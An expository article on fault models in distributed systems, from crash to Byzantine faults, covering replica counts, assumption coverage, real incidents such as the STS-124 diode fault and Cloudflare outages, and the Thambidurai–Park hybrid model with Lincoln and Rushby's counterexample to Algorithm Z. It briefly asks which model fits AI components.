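# Fault models between crash and Byzantine failure, and which of them fits AI components

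## Crash faults, Byzantine faults and the space between them

A distributed system is a set of computers that work together by exchanging messages. Its fault model is the designer's stated assumption about what broken parts can do and how many there can be. Two fault models dominate the field. In the crash model, a broken computer stops. In the Byzantine model, it may do anything, including sending false messages and acting with other broken computers against the rest. Tolerating Byzantine faults takes more machines and messages than tolerating crashes, so researchers have proposed many models in between. Anyone who builds AI components into a distributed system faces the same choice of model, for parts that may err together or pursue goals nobody has verified. Every intermediate model rules out some of the behaviour that the Byzantine model allows. Either something outside the broken part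 enforces that restriction, or the designer only predicts that the part will keep to it.

### Replication and agreement

A service that runs on one server is only as reliable as that server's processor. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, describes the usual remedy, which is to run copies of the server, called replicas, on separate machines that fail independently because they are physically and electrically isolated. If the program is deterministic, and every correct replica starts in the same state and processes the same requests in the same order, then every correct replica produces the same output. The difficulty is getting the correct replicas to agree on which requests to process and in what order.

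Suppose a few replicas of a program control the sluice gate of a dam. Each starts with a proposed command, "open" or "shut", and they have to settle on one. This is the consensus problem. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) sets two conditions on the decision: no two correct replicas may decide on different values, and if all replicas start with the same value, any decision must be that value. These are safety conditions, which means roughly that they rule out wrong decisions. Liveness, which the paper calls termination, is the separate requirement that every correct replica eventually decides. Replicas that never issue a command satisfy safety but leave the gate uncontrolled. If each replica instead acts immediately on its initial value, they satisfy liveness, but half may open the gate while the other half shut it.

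### The two extremes

A replica with a crash fault follows its protocol correctly up to some moment, then stops and sends nothing. Dwork and colleagues call this "fail-stop", but the term often means something stronger. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* uses it for a processor that halts before an erroneous change of state becomes visible to others. The other processors can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives for them to read. After a plain crash, the surviving replicas have no such help and notice only that messages have stopped.

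A replica with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The problem is hard because participants can equivocate, that is, tell different receivers different things when all should hear the same. This can happen without a traitor. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input unit can put a marginal signal on a shared wire, which some processors will read as 0 and others as 1. Canini's lecture slides from the Saudi university KAUST list software bugs and hardware failures, as well as break-ins, as causes of arbitrary behaviour.

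The assumption that a faulty component might do anything was originally motivated by caution about aircraft. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) traces the work to SIFT, a 1970s aircraft control system whose designers had to keep several clocks synchronized even if one was faulty. They ignored only behaviour that they could prove sufficiently improbable, so they assumed nothing about how the faulty clock would behave. They found that they needed three good clocks to mask the faulty one, or four clocks in total.

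Before *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), people generally assumed that three machines were enough to tolerate one fault, according to Lamport's note on the paper. The sluice gate shows why three are not enough. Suppose replica A reads the water gauge and sends the resulting command to B and C, which then report to each other what A sent. B receives "open" from A, and a report from C that A sent "shut". Either A is faulty and sent two different commands, or C is faulty and misreported A's command. B receives the same messages in both cases, and since A may be correct, B has to follow "open". But if A did send different commands, C received "shut" from A and a report of "open" from B. By the same reasoning, C has to follow "shut", so two correct replicas disagree.

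A fourth replica, D, breaks the tie. If A is correct and C is faulty, B receives "open" from A, "open" relayed through D and "shut" through C, so the majority is right. If A is faulty, then B, C and D are all correct and faithfully relay what A sent them. Each therefore has the same three values, applies the same rule and carries out the same command, although that command may be a bad one.

### Networks, quorums and the number of replicas

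All of this assumed that a replica can tell when a message is missing, which depends on the network. A synchronous network has known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one processor can run than another. Silence past the limit therefore proves a fault. An asynchronous network has no such limits, so a stopped replica looks just like a slow one. *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1987) cites earlier work by Fischer and others showing that no deterministic consensus protocol, meaning one that makes no random choices, can tolerate even a single failure in such a network. Dwork and colleagues introduced partial synchrony as a compromise. In one version, the limits exist but are unknown. In the other, the limits are known but hold only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time, before which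 messages may arrive late or never.

Dwork and colleagues require a consensus protocol to be safe however badly the network behaves, but live only once the network has settled down. They reject the alternative of picking a generous timeout and declaring any replica that misses it faulty. If the timeout turned out to be too short, every replica would soon be declared faulty, and a consensus protocol guarantees nothing about what faulty replicas decide. A protocol that is correct whenever the network eventually settles must also be safe before it settles. If two correct replicas disagreed during a bad period, they would do so at some definite time, and the network could still settle afterwards. The protocol would then have failed in a run where it was supposed to work.

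Under partial synchrony, the standard requirement is 2f+1 replicas to tolerate f crashes and 3f+1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults. A replica can wait for replies from at most n−f of the n replicas, because the other f may never respond. With crash faults, any two groups of n−f need to share only one replica, which can pass on what the earlier group decided. With Byzantine faults, that shared replica might itself be faulty, so the groups must share at least f+1 replicas, which guarantees that at least one is correct. A quorum is the number of matching votes a decision needs, which is two out of three replicas to tolerate one crash and three out of four to tolerate one Byzantine fault. Tolerating two faults takes five replicas for crashes and seven for Byzantine faults.

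Dwork and colleagues compiled the minimum for each class of fault and each kind of network:

| Fault class | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | no limit on f | 2f+1 | impossible |
| Omission (messages go missing) | no limit on f | 2f+1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with unforgeable signatures | no limit on f | 3f+1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f+1 | 3f+1 | impossible |

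As the third row shows, signatures let correct replicas in a synchronous network agree no matter how many others are faulty. If A sends "open" to B and "shut" to C, B and C will compare the two signed orders, which prove that A equivocated. This advantage disappears once messages can be late, because a replica may have to decide before the second order arrives.

The entry "no limit on f" applies only to agreement on a value that one designated sender has signed. If the replicas then compute something from that value and a client has to decide which output to believe, f faulty replicas can still outvote a smaller number of correct ones. For the client to get the correct output, Schneider gives 2f+1 replicas under Byzantine faults and f+1 under fail-stop faults, where any output that appears is correct.

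### The classes in between

Designers have found both extremes unsatisfactory. In *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems*, Treaster says the Byzantine model may be unrealistically broad and reports that critics find fail-stop too simple because it misses faults such as random memory corruption. The fault models in between differ in how much a faulty replica can get wrong.

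The mildest step beyond a crash is an omission fault, in which the replica keeps running and follows its protocol but fails to send or receive some messages. Failures to receive are easy to underestimate because the replica continues with incomplete information and no sign that anything is missing. In a timing fault, the replica takes the right action too early or too late. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) notes that this class makes sense only where a known time limit exists. In a partially synchronous network, a message may be late because of the network rather than a faulty replica.

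In the faults described so far, every message that arrives is correct. Powell separates these timing faults from value faults, which he divides by whether the receiver can detect the error. If a gate command arrives as gibberish or fails its checksum, the receiver discards it and is no worse off than if nothing had arrived. But the receiver cannot tell that a well-formed "shut" is wrong when the gauge calls for "open", and only comparison with other replicas will expose the error. Barborak and colleagues call the failure to produce a correct result from correct inputs an incorrect computation fault. They place it below the Byzantine class because the error looks the same to all observers, which means the faulty replica does not equivocate.

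The next class is the Byzantine fault with unforgeable signatures. A faulty replica may behave arbitrarily, except that it cannot forge a correct replica's signed message or alter one undetected. Without signatures, a faulty replica may do anything, and Barborak and colleagues describe this full Byzantine class as the universal set of faults.

Barborak and colleagues present all these fault classes as nested, each containing the milder ones, so a protocol that handles a wider class also handles the narrower ones. The nesting is partly a matter of definition, though. A replica whose only fault is occasional lateness has little in common with one that is punctual but sometimes wrong, and they include the late replica in the wider class only by counting lateness as a kind of miscalculation. They acknowledge that timing checks can miss errors in the data and that data checks can miss errors in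 timing.

Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1985), in *Atomic Broadcast*, designed a family of protocols running from omission faults alone to faults of any type, and found that protocols become more complex and take more resources to build and run as they tolerate more. Hardware also needs more units to tolerate a wider range of faults. Powell describes GUARDS, a computer architecture of the late 1990s for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, which came in versions with different numbers of units. Four units covered arbitrary faults. Three sufficed with authentication, which GUARDS provided through a keyed checksum, and two sufficed if units could only crash. In the two-unit version, each unit carried self-checking to turn an internal error into a halt. Each reduction in units depended on a mechanism like these, and is justified only to the extent that the mechanism works.

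### A crash halfway through sending

Sorting a real fault into these classes is harder than the definitions suggest. Suppose A has decided on "open" and sends the command to B, but its power supply fails before it can send anything to C and D. Bieniusa, in *Fault-tolerance in Message-Passing Distributed Systems*, stresses that this can happen even if the network never loses a message. The model of Dwork and colleagues also allows for it, because a replica sends to one receiver at a time and can stop between any two sends. According to Schneider, the hard part of designing an agreement protocol is coping with a sender that fails partway through sending.

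A only crashed, but to the others the fault looks like equivocation, because B received a command and C and D did not. A classification based on what receivers observe, such as the Thambidurai–Park division into benign, symmetric and asymmetric faults, can therefore put a simple power failure in its worst class. B, C and D also cannot distinguish the crash from an omission fault in A, which would have left them with the same evidence.

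One difference from real equivocation remains, and protocols exploit it. The only message A got out was true, so if B relays it, C and D fill a gap and never have to choose between contradictory commands. B may also crash while relaying, having reached only C. In a synchronous network, a protocol for f crashes therefore repeats the relaying for f+1 rounds, so that at least one round passes without a crash. After that round, all surviving replicas hold the same values. The protocol can do without a fourth replica only because it assumes that A could stop but could not send "shut" to C.

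### Four ways to weaken the Byzantine assumption

Even the full Byzantine model limits the adversary. Barborak and colleagues cite a list by Chor and Coan: the adversary controls fewer than a third of the processors, cannot predict random events and must respect the system's timing, and disrupting a link counts as corrupting a processor at one end of it. Weaker models restrict the adversary further, in four main ways.

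One intermediate approach is to count classes of fault separately. A system that must survive two faulty replicas, only one of which may send false values, needs protection from equivocation by only one replica. That replica can still behave arbitrarily. The model limits only the number of such replicas, and this limit is a forecast because usually nothing enforces it.

Another approach is to limit what a faulty replica is able to do. Signatures do this, and so does giving each machine a small protected component that can crash but cannot misbehave. With such components, *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) puts the requirement under partial synchrony at 2f+1 replicas, the same as for crashes, although an attacker may control everything else in f of them. (The paper calls this the hybrid failure model, a name other authors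 use for models that count crash and Byzantine faults separately.) The restriction is enforced from outside the faulty part, for as long as the cryptography or the protection holds.

A designer can also assume a limit on how far faulty replicas coordinate with network failures. The figure 3f+1 allows for the case where f correct replicas are cut off while f faulty ones answer in their place. If an attacker who controls some machines does not also control the network, that case may be rare enough to exclude, and the model can set a single limit on the total number of faulty and cut-off replicas. Excluding it relies on a prediction about attackers that calls for caution. Castro and Liskov observe in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that delaying correct machines, or the messages between them, is generally easier than taking one over.

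Finally, a fault model can include the assumption that a participant departs from the protocol exactly when doing so raises its own utility, which the designer knows. The designer then sets the rewards so that following the protocol gives it the highest utility. The participant may be fully able to equivocate, and only the rewards deter it. If the designer is wrong about what the participant wants, nothing in the protocol limits what it does.

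## How to judge a fault assumption: the probability that it holds

Every fault model contains at least one assumption that may be false. A replica assumed to fail only by crashing may send a wrong command, or two replicas may fail when the designer allowed for only one. In 1992 Powell proposed judging such assumptions by the probability that they hold in the real system, which he called assumption coverage. He repeated the idea in his 2004 lecture, with a worked example where the assumption that holds more often is sometimes the worse choice.

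### Coverage as a ceiling on reliability

Suppose a designer has proved that the sluice-gate replicas always agree as long as assumption X holds. The chance that they agree in the real system is then

P(agree) = P(agree | X) × P(X) + ε

where P(X) is the coverage. The proof brings P(agree | X) to 1, provided the program matches the protocol. The term ε stands for runs in which X fails and the replicas happen to agree anyway. Nobody can rely on that kind of luck, so coverage is in practice the highest reliability the designer can claim. At a coverage of 0.999, one mission in a thousand runs without any guarantee, however good the proof. Kopetz (2004) wants designers to plan for that mission as well, with a "never-give-up" strategy that starts once reality has violated the fault hypothesis (his name for the fault model).

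Most systems depend on several assumptions, and all of them have to hold for the whole mission. In one of Powell's examples, replicas fail only by crashing, at most k of them fail, and every message arrives within a fixed time. The timing assumption is especially fragile because each new message could break it. If a system sends one message per second for ten hours, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost or late, there is about a 3.5% chance that at least one of the 36,000 messages breaks the assumption. This is a good reason to use protocols like those of Dwork and colleagues, which stay safe when messages are late.

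The coverage of two assumptions can sometimes be compared without estimating either one. If assumption Y holds whenever assumption X does, Y's coverage is at least as high as X's. The Byzantine assumption allows every behavior that the crash assumption allows, so its coverage is never lower for the same limit on the number of faults. A protocol that works when either of two assumptions holds has at least the coverage of the more probable one.

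A more permissive fault assumption has higher coverage, but it also needs more replicas, and more replicas means more faults. A designer therefore can't choose an assumption by coverage alone.

### Two replicas or four

In Powell's example, machines run for five years on average before failing, and each mission lasts ten hours with no repairs. If λ is the failure rate and T the mission length, the probability that a given machine fails during a mission is about λT, which is 10/43,800 or 0.00023. The formulas and figures below follow from his model if machines fail independently.

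Tolerating one arbitrary fault takes four replicas, and the system is lost if two of them fail. Four replicas form six pairs, and both members of a given pair fail with probability (λT)². The probability of losing the system is therefore about 6(λT)², or about 313 lost missions in a billion.

In a synchronous network, two replicas are enough to tolerate one crash. Let p be the share of faults that are crashes, and let λT be the approximate probability that a given replica fails. The pair is lost if both replicas fail, which has probability (λT)². Powell also counts the pair as lost as soon as either replica fails in any way other than crashing, which has probability 2(1−p)λT. The total is about 2(1−p)λT + (λT)².

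If every fault is a crash, the pair fails in only 52 missions in a billion, a sixth of the figure for four replicas. Its advantage disappears when the two totals are equal:

2(1−p)λT + (λT)² = 6(λT)²

1−p = 2.5λT ≈ 0.00057

The designs therefore break even at p ≈ 0.9994. If more than about one fault in 1,750 is something other than a crash, four replicas are the better choice. The same method gives the figures for two tolerated faults, which take three replicas under the crash assumption and seven under the Byzantine one. In missions lost per billion:

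| Share of faults that are crashes (p) | 2 replicas, crash | 4 replicas, Byzantine | 3 replicas, crash | 7 replicas, Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,618 | 313 | 6,849 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 509 | 313 | 685 | 0.4 |
| 0.9999 | 98 | 313 | 68 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 52 | 313 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

A single machine would fail in about 228,000 missions in a billion, so all four designs are a large improvement. But in the top two rows, three crash-only replicas do worse than two. The third machine protects against a second crash, but it can also fail in some other way, so adding it reduces mission failures only if p is above about 0.9998. Three crash-only replicas would do better than seven Byzantine-tolerant ones only if p exceeded 0.9999994.

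The break-even point also depends on how reliable the hardware is. If machines become ten times as reliable, double faults become a hundred times rarer but non-crash faults only ten times rarer, so the crash assumption has to be ten times as accurate to justify the smaller system.

Designers can partly control p. Self-checking, as in the two-unit version of GUARDS, raises p by turning internal errors into halts. When such a mechanism enforces a restriction, the restriction's coverage depends on how often the mechanism works.

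### How well anyone can know p

Showing that p is high enough takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one fault in 1,750 is something other than a crash, an engineer would have to examine about 5,250 faults and find that all of them were crashes. At one fault per machine every five years, that takes about 26,000 machine-years of operation. An operator of 100,000 servers accumulates that much operation in about three months, but a builder of a few spacecraft never will.

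Engineers without such data tend to rely on experience. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll, of the avionics maker Honeywell, estimates that a typical designer 20 years into a career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems. Safety-critical systems usually must have a failure probability below one in 10 million to one in a billion per hour. So when a designer calls a fault impossible, it means only that the fault has not occurred in those 5,000 hours. Designers also see few of the units that fail in service, because about 90% of failures are transient and the unit is never returned.

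Driscoll collects faults that designers would have ruled out. One appeared on 13 May 2008, during fuelling for the Space Shuttle mission STS-124, when one of the shuttle's four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, only two still agreed, and during troubleshooting those two split as well. The computers and the links between them were all healthy. The fault was a crack through a diode in a separate box that sent messages to all four computers over a shared data bus. The cracked diode acted as a capacitor, so the voltage of each message built up gradually. Some computers registered the first bits and others missed them, depending on their input thresholds and on losses along the line. The box repeated the bad messages 25 times a second.

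The crash model does not cover this fault, because the box never stopped sending. Five participants, counting the box, satisfy the 3f+1 requirement for one Byzantine fault, but the machines also have to run a protocol that reconciles what each of them received. Driscoll warns that schemes for voting out a disagreeing machine can make such a fault worse, since they may remove healthy computers one after another.

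Such a fault had occurred on a shuttle data bus before, in a laboratory. A technician fitted the wrong resistor at the end of the cable, and reflected signals formed a standing wave. Two of the four computers happened to sit where the wave was strong and two where it was weak, so they split into two pairs.

In another of Driscoll's cases, a customer assumed that a faulty signal line could only be stuck at one value. A transformer between two boxes would block a constant signal, so the customer considered the second box safe. In the laboratory, an input did get stuck, and the constant current through the transformer eventually looked like a short circuit to the chip driving the line. The chip's protection repeatedly switched the output off, reset itself and switched the output back on. The line then carried a rapidly alternating signal, which passes through a transformer. The second box survived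 only because Driscoll's team, drawing on past experience, had added a filter against arbitrary noise.

Driscoll picked these cases because they are strange, so they show that such faults happen but are little evidence of how often. He thinks the literature under-reports them, partly because engineers don't consider a once-in-a-lifetime fault worth a paper.

Better figures are available for data centres. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of about 0.01% at Google for processors that silently compute wrong results, and 4% a year for ordinary server faults. If those rates are comparable, roughly one fault in 400 is not a crash, which is more than four times the rate of one in 1,750 at which Powell's two designs break even.

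Other faults outside the crash class are much milder. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes an outage on 2 November 2020 at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. A network switch that carried traffic for a cluster of three replicas partly failed for six minutes. The replicas stored configuration data using Raft, a popular consensus protocol for crash faults. Replica 1 lost contact with the leader, replica 3, but could still reach replica 2, which could reach both. Replica 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while replica 2 kept voting for replica 3. The cluster could not accept writes until the switch recovered.

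By then, databases that relied on the cluster had promoted new primary copies. A software defect forced a rebuild of the remaining copies, and the authentication database was overloaded during the rebuild. Cloudflare's API and customer dashboard were degraded for more than six and a half hours.

Lianza and Snook first called the fault Byzantine because the replicas had conflicting views of which machines were up. In a postscript, they report that other specialists corrected them and classed it as an omission fault. The correction is right, since messages went missing but no replica sent a false one. The outage is evidence against designing only for clean crashes, but not evidence for using a Byzantine protocol. Under partial synchrony, tolerating f omission faults takes 2f+1 replicas, the same as for crashes, so Cloudflare's three replicas were enough for a protocol that tolerates one omission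 fault.

### The assumption that the Byzantine model keeps

The Byzantine model makes no assumption about what a faulty replica does, but it still assumes a limit on how many replicas are faulty. In Powell's four-replica design, the 313 missions lost in a billion are exactly those in which more than one replica fails. The coverage of the Byzantine assumption there is therefore about 0.9999997, and it is lower for less reliable machines or longer missions.

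Frank and colleagues made the same calculation for replicas that each have a 1% chance of failing. Three replicas running Raft are safe and live with 99.97% probability if all faults are crashes. Four replicas running PBFT, the protocol from Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reach 99.94% if all faults are Byzantine. Textbooks describe both systems simply as tolerating one fault.

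Systems with the same fault limit f can also differ in how likely they are to fail. PBFT has the same f with five replicas as with four, because f = 2 requires seven, but the fifth replica makes it safer. With five replicas, PBFT waits for four matching votes, and any two groups of four share at least three members. If two of those three are faulty, a correct one remains, so the system stays safe through two faults, although it stays live through only one. Frank and colleagues find that the fifth replica cuts the chance of a safety failure by a factor of up to 60, from about 590 in a million to 10, but raises the chance of losing liveness from about 590 in a million to 980.

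Seven replicas are less safe than five by this measure, at 34 in a million. Both systems become unsafe at the third fault, but there are 35 ways to pick three faulty machines out of seven and ten ways out of five. For the sluice gate, where a wrong command may be worse than none, five replicas could be the better choice.

Counting faults also ignores differences in reliability between machines. Frank and colleagues calculate that seven Raft replicas, each with an 8% chance of failing, are 99.88% reliable together. Replacing three of them with machines that have a 1% chance of failing raises this only to 99.98%, because the protocol may store data on the less reliable machines alone. Requiring every quorum to include one of the more reliable machines would raise the chance of keeping the data to 99.994%.

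The same proof can therefore provide very different levels of assurance in different systems. Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004), in *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, examined an aerospace design whose guarantees hold up to a maximum number of faults. They modelled 12,600 configurations. The chance of exceeding that maximum during a one-hour mission ranged from below one in 100 billion to above one in a thousand. It also depended heavily on whether the faults were benign, symmetric or asymmetric, that is, whether receivers could detect them and whether all receivers saw the same thing.

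### Faults with a common cause

These estimates all treat faults as independent. Frank and colleagues think that protocols with a limit f implicitly make the same assumption. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) says instead that Byzantine guarantees follow from an explicit limit on faulty replicas and do not assume statistical independence. The two sources differ mostly in which step they are discussing. A proof needs only the limit, and if at most one replica fails, the cause is irrelevant. The designer assumes independence when estimating how likely the limit is to hold, because 6(λT)² multiplies the chance of one failure by the chance of another.

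Even a small share of common-cause faults makes that estimate badly wrong. Suppose that 1% of each machine's faults in Powell's example come from events that hit every replica at once, such as a bad software update. Such an event occurs with probability 0.01λT, or in about 2,280 missions in a billion. A system of four Byzantine-tolerant replicas then fails in about 2,590 missions in a billion, eight times the earlier figure. Going from four replicas to seven cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 750 if faults are independent, but by only 12% with the common cause. In the four-replica system, common causes produce more failures than coinciding independent faults once they account for more than one fault in 730.

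Such causes occur in practice. Schneider's physical and electrical isolation keeps one machine's power failure from affecting the others, but it does not protect against a bug they all share. On 18 November 2025, much of Cloudflare's network returned errors in place of websites. The blog post *Anatomy of a Failure* (2025) traces this to a missing filter in a database query, a fixed memory limit and an error that the program did not handle. The program stopped, which is about as mild as a fault can be. But every copy of the program has the same limit, so adding copies does not protect against an input that exceeds it.

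Frank and colleagues list planned reboots, software rollouts and disks exposed to the same vibration or temperature as further common causes. They also include attacks on security hardware, where one newly discovered flaw exposes every machine of that type. AI models may similarly share errors, for instance when they all judge from the same corrupted evidence, a problem that *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* addresses. Frank and colleagues say that modeling correlated failures well is still an open problem, and their own tables omit such failures.

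A fault model can account for correlated failures. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) replaces the single number f with a list of sets of machines that may fail together. Suppose sluice-gate replicas C and D share a power supply, while A and B each have their own. The list is then {A}, {B} and {C, D}. Since C and D can fail together, they count as one machine, so the system effectively has three, which is too few to tolerate a Byzantine fault without signatures. Adding a fifth replica with its own supply would fix this. The designer still has to predict which machines may fail together, and the list will omit any dependency that nobody noticed.

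## The Thambidurai–Park model: benign, symmetric and asymmetric faults

A fault model with a single limit f treats every fault as Byzantine, the worst kind. Without signatures, four replicas tolerate one Byzantine fault and seven tolerate two, so under this model a fifth and a sixth replica add hardware that can fail but don't increase the number of faults the system tolerates. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, find this counterintuitive, because a well-organised system of five or six replicas can survive more faults of the simpler kinds than a system of four.

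Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, proposed sorting faults into three classes and limiting the number tolerated in each. A system designed this way still tolerates some replicas that behave arbitrarily, but it needs less hardware to tolerate a dead power supply than a replica that sends conflicting commands.

The Thambidurai–Park model came out of MAFT, the Multicomputer Architecture for Fault-Tolerance, which the Allied-Signal Aerospace Company of Columbia, Maryland, developed for flight control. Kieckhafer (1990), in *MAFT*, gives the target as less than one failure in 10 billion hours of operation. *The MAFT architecture for distributed fault tolerance*, a 1988 paper that Thambidurai co-wrote, describes a special-purpose hardware processor that handles fault tolerance so that the application programs don't have to. The fault model suits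 this kind of machine, since it assumes a few replicas, known time limits on every message and no digital signatures.

### The three classes

The model classifies a faulty replica by what happens when it should send one value to all the others.

A fault is benign if every correct receiver can detect it on its own. The message may be missing or late, or it may fail a checksum or a format test. A fault is symmetric if every correct receiver gets the same wrong value and the value looks valid. All other faults are asymmetric. A replica with an asymmetric fault may send different values to different receivers, or nothing to some of them. This class is the same as the ordinary Byzantine fault.

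Thambidurai and Park called the classes nonmalicious, symmetric malicious and asymmetric malicious. Lincoln and Rushby renamed them manifest, symmetric and arbitrary, because they found it unhelpful to attribute malice to hardware.

Walter and Suri, in *The Customizable Fault/Error Model for Dependable Distributed Systems*, give the example of a value that must lie between 0 and 100 and should be 50. If a faulty replica sends 30 to one receiver and 70 to another, the fault is asymmetric. Both values pass the range check, so the receivers detect the fault only when they compare what they got. If the replica sends 130 to both, each rejects it at once, and the fault is benign. If it sends 30 to both, the fault is symmetric, and comparing doesn't reveal it because the values match.

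A fault's class therefore depends on the receivers' checks as well as on the fault itself. If the receivers accepted only values between 45 and 55, the 30 and the 70 would both be benign. Walter and Suri call this fault transformation, and it is the part of the model that a designer can enforce from outside the faulty replica. The designer still has to predict how many replicas will send a wrong command that passes every check, and whether they will send it to everyone.

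### Borderline cases

A replica that sends different garbage to each receiver still has a benign fault, because every receiver detects that its message is bad and can record the same error.

A replica that sends a good value to some receivers and garbage to the others has an asymmetric fault. None of its messages could mislead anyone, but some receivers now hold a command and others hold an error, so they have to be brought back into agreement. A replica that crashes halfway through sending, or whose messages arrive late on only some of its links, also has an asymmetric fault. Lincoln and Rushby also count a replica as asymmetric if it is healthy when the protocol starts and crashes before the end.

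This is a demanding requirement for a common fault. Lincoln and Rushby suggested that such cases might warrant their own class. *Modular Model-Checking of a Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Protocol* (Jones and Pike, 2017) later added an "omissive-asymmetric" class to one version of its model, for replicas that send the right value to some receivers and nothing to the rest.

A fault can be asymmetric even on a shared data bus, where all the receivers listen to the same wire. The box with the cracked diode on the Space Shuttle sent its messages over such a bus, and the four computers registered different bits.

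The model classifies only replicas, so it has no class for a broken link between two healthy ones. The designer has to attribute the fault to the replica at one end. Walter and Suri attribute it to the sender, which makes the sender asymmetric if its other links still work. Lincoln and Rushby prove that the designer can instead attribute it to the receiver as a symmetric fault. For example, if the link from A to B turns "open" into "shut", B reports "shut" to everyone, as a symmetric-faulty replica would. Attributing the fault to the receiver is usually better if the system can tolerate only one asymmetric fault. If several of A's links fail together, it may take less redundancy to count A as faulty than to count each receiver as faulty.

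Walter and Suri exclude from the three classes both design flaws and common-mode failures, in which one cause makes several replicas fail together. They call these faults intolerable and assume they are very improbable. The classification therefore doesn't help with a bug that all the replicas share.

### The Oral Messages algorithm

Thambidurai and Park built on an algorithm from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which Lamport and colleagues designed for Byzantine faults alone. One replica, the transmitter, has a value that all the others, the receivers, need to know. The algorithm has to meet two requirements:

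- Agreement: all correct receivers settle on the same value for the transmitter.
- Validity: if the transmitter is correct, they settle on the value it sent.

If every replica has its own sensor reading to share, the system runs the algorithm once for each replica, with that replica as the transmitter. This larger task is called interactive consistency.

The algorithm is called Oral Messages, or OM, because a faulty replica can misreport a message it received, as a person can when relaying something by word of mouth. It assumes that messages between correct replicas arrive intact, that a receiver can identify the sender of each message, and that a receiver can detect a missing message. The designer chooses the number of relay rounds, m.

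OM(0) has no relay round. The transmitter sends its value, and each receiver uses what it gets, or a fixed default if it gets nothing. For larger m, OM(m) works as follows:

1. The transmitter sends its value to every receiver.
2. Each receiver passes on the value it got, or the default if it got none, to the other receivers. It does this by acting as the transmitter in a fresh run of OM(m−1), which leaves out the original transmitter.
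3. Each receiver now has one value directly from the transmitter and one through each of the other receivers. It takes the majority value, or the default if there is no majority.

With four replicas and one relay round, the transmitter sends three messages and each of the three receivers sends two, for a total of nine. With seven replicas and two relay rounds, the receivers also relay and vote on each other's reports, which brings the total to 156. The extra round stops a faulty receiver from causing disagreement by sending the others conflicting reports of the transmitter's message.

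OM(m) tolerates m Byzantine faults if n > 3m, which is the minimum without signatures.

### Algorithm Z and its bound

OM wastes replicas when some of the faults are only silences. Take six replicas of the sluice-gate program, A, B, C, D, F and G. (There is no replica E, because that letter will stand for an error.) A is a correct transmitter and sends "open". C and D have crashed, and B falsely reports that A said "shut". If the default is "shut", F ends up with these votes after one relay round:

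- "open", directly from A
- "open", through G
- "shut", from B
- "shut", the default for C
- "shut", the default for D

F shuts the gate by three votes to two, and so does G. Two crashed replicas have voted with the faulty one.

Thambidurai and Park's Algorithm Z changes OM in two places. When a value is missing or detectably bad, the receiver records an error value, E, and passes on E when it relays. It then discards every E before taking the majority. In the example, F discards the votes of C and D and opens the gate by two votes to one.

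Thambidurai and Park gave this condition for the algorithm to work:

n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m ≥ a

Here n is the number of replicas, m is the number of relay rounds, and a, s and b are the largest numbers of asymmetric, symmetric and benign faults that the system must survive at the same time. In the example, a = 1, s = 0, b = 2 and m = 1, so the right-hand side is 5 and six replicas are enough.

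The first condition comes from counting votes. With a correct transmitter and one relay round, there are n − 1 receivers, of which the b benign ones cast no votes, up to a + s cast wrong votes, and the remaining n − 1 − b − (a + s) cast right ones. The right votes must outnumber the wrong ones, so n must exceed 2(a + s) + b + 1. Each further relay round removes one more voter, because a replica does not vote on its own message, so with m rounds the 1 becomes m.

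The second condition concerns an asymmetric transmitter. At most a − 1 of its receivers can also be asymmetric, and the receivers have m − 1 relay rounds left to agree on what each of them heard. The same step repeats with one fewer asymmetric replica and one fewer round each time, so there must be enough rounds to reach a stage with no asymmetric replicas.

If the designer uses as few rounds as possible, m equals a and the condition becomes n > 3a + 2s + b. Tolerating each additional asymmetric fault therefore requires three more replicas, each symmetric fault two more and each benign fault one more. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) gives the same inequality for a class of algorithms that solve an easier problem, in which the replicas' values only have to end up close together.

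Because receivers have to be able to detect a missing message, the algorithm can't be used as it stands in a partially synchronous network.

### A silent transmitter and one lying receiver

Thambidurai and Park published a proof that Algorithm Z works under this condition. Lincoln and Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, tried to check the proof by computer and found that the algorithm is wrong.

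Their simplest counterexample has five replicas and one relay round. The transmitter, A, has crashed, F has an asymmetric fault, and B, C and D are correct. The bound requires more than 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 replicas, so the system should tolerate these faults.

B, C and D receive nothing from A, so each records E and relays it to the others. F sends "open" to B and "shut" to C. B now has three E's (its own and those from C and D) and F's "open". It discards the E's, which leaves only F's vote, so it opens the gate. C also discards its E's and is left with F's "shut", so it shuts the gate.

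More replicas would not help. With a hundred correct receivers, each would discard a hundred E's and adopt whatever value the one faulty replica, F, sent.

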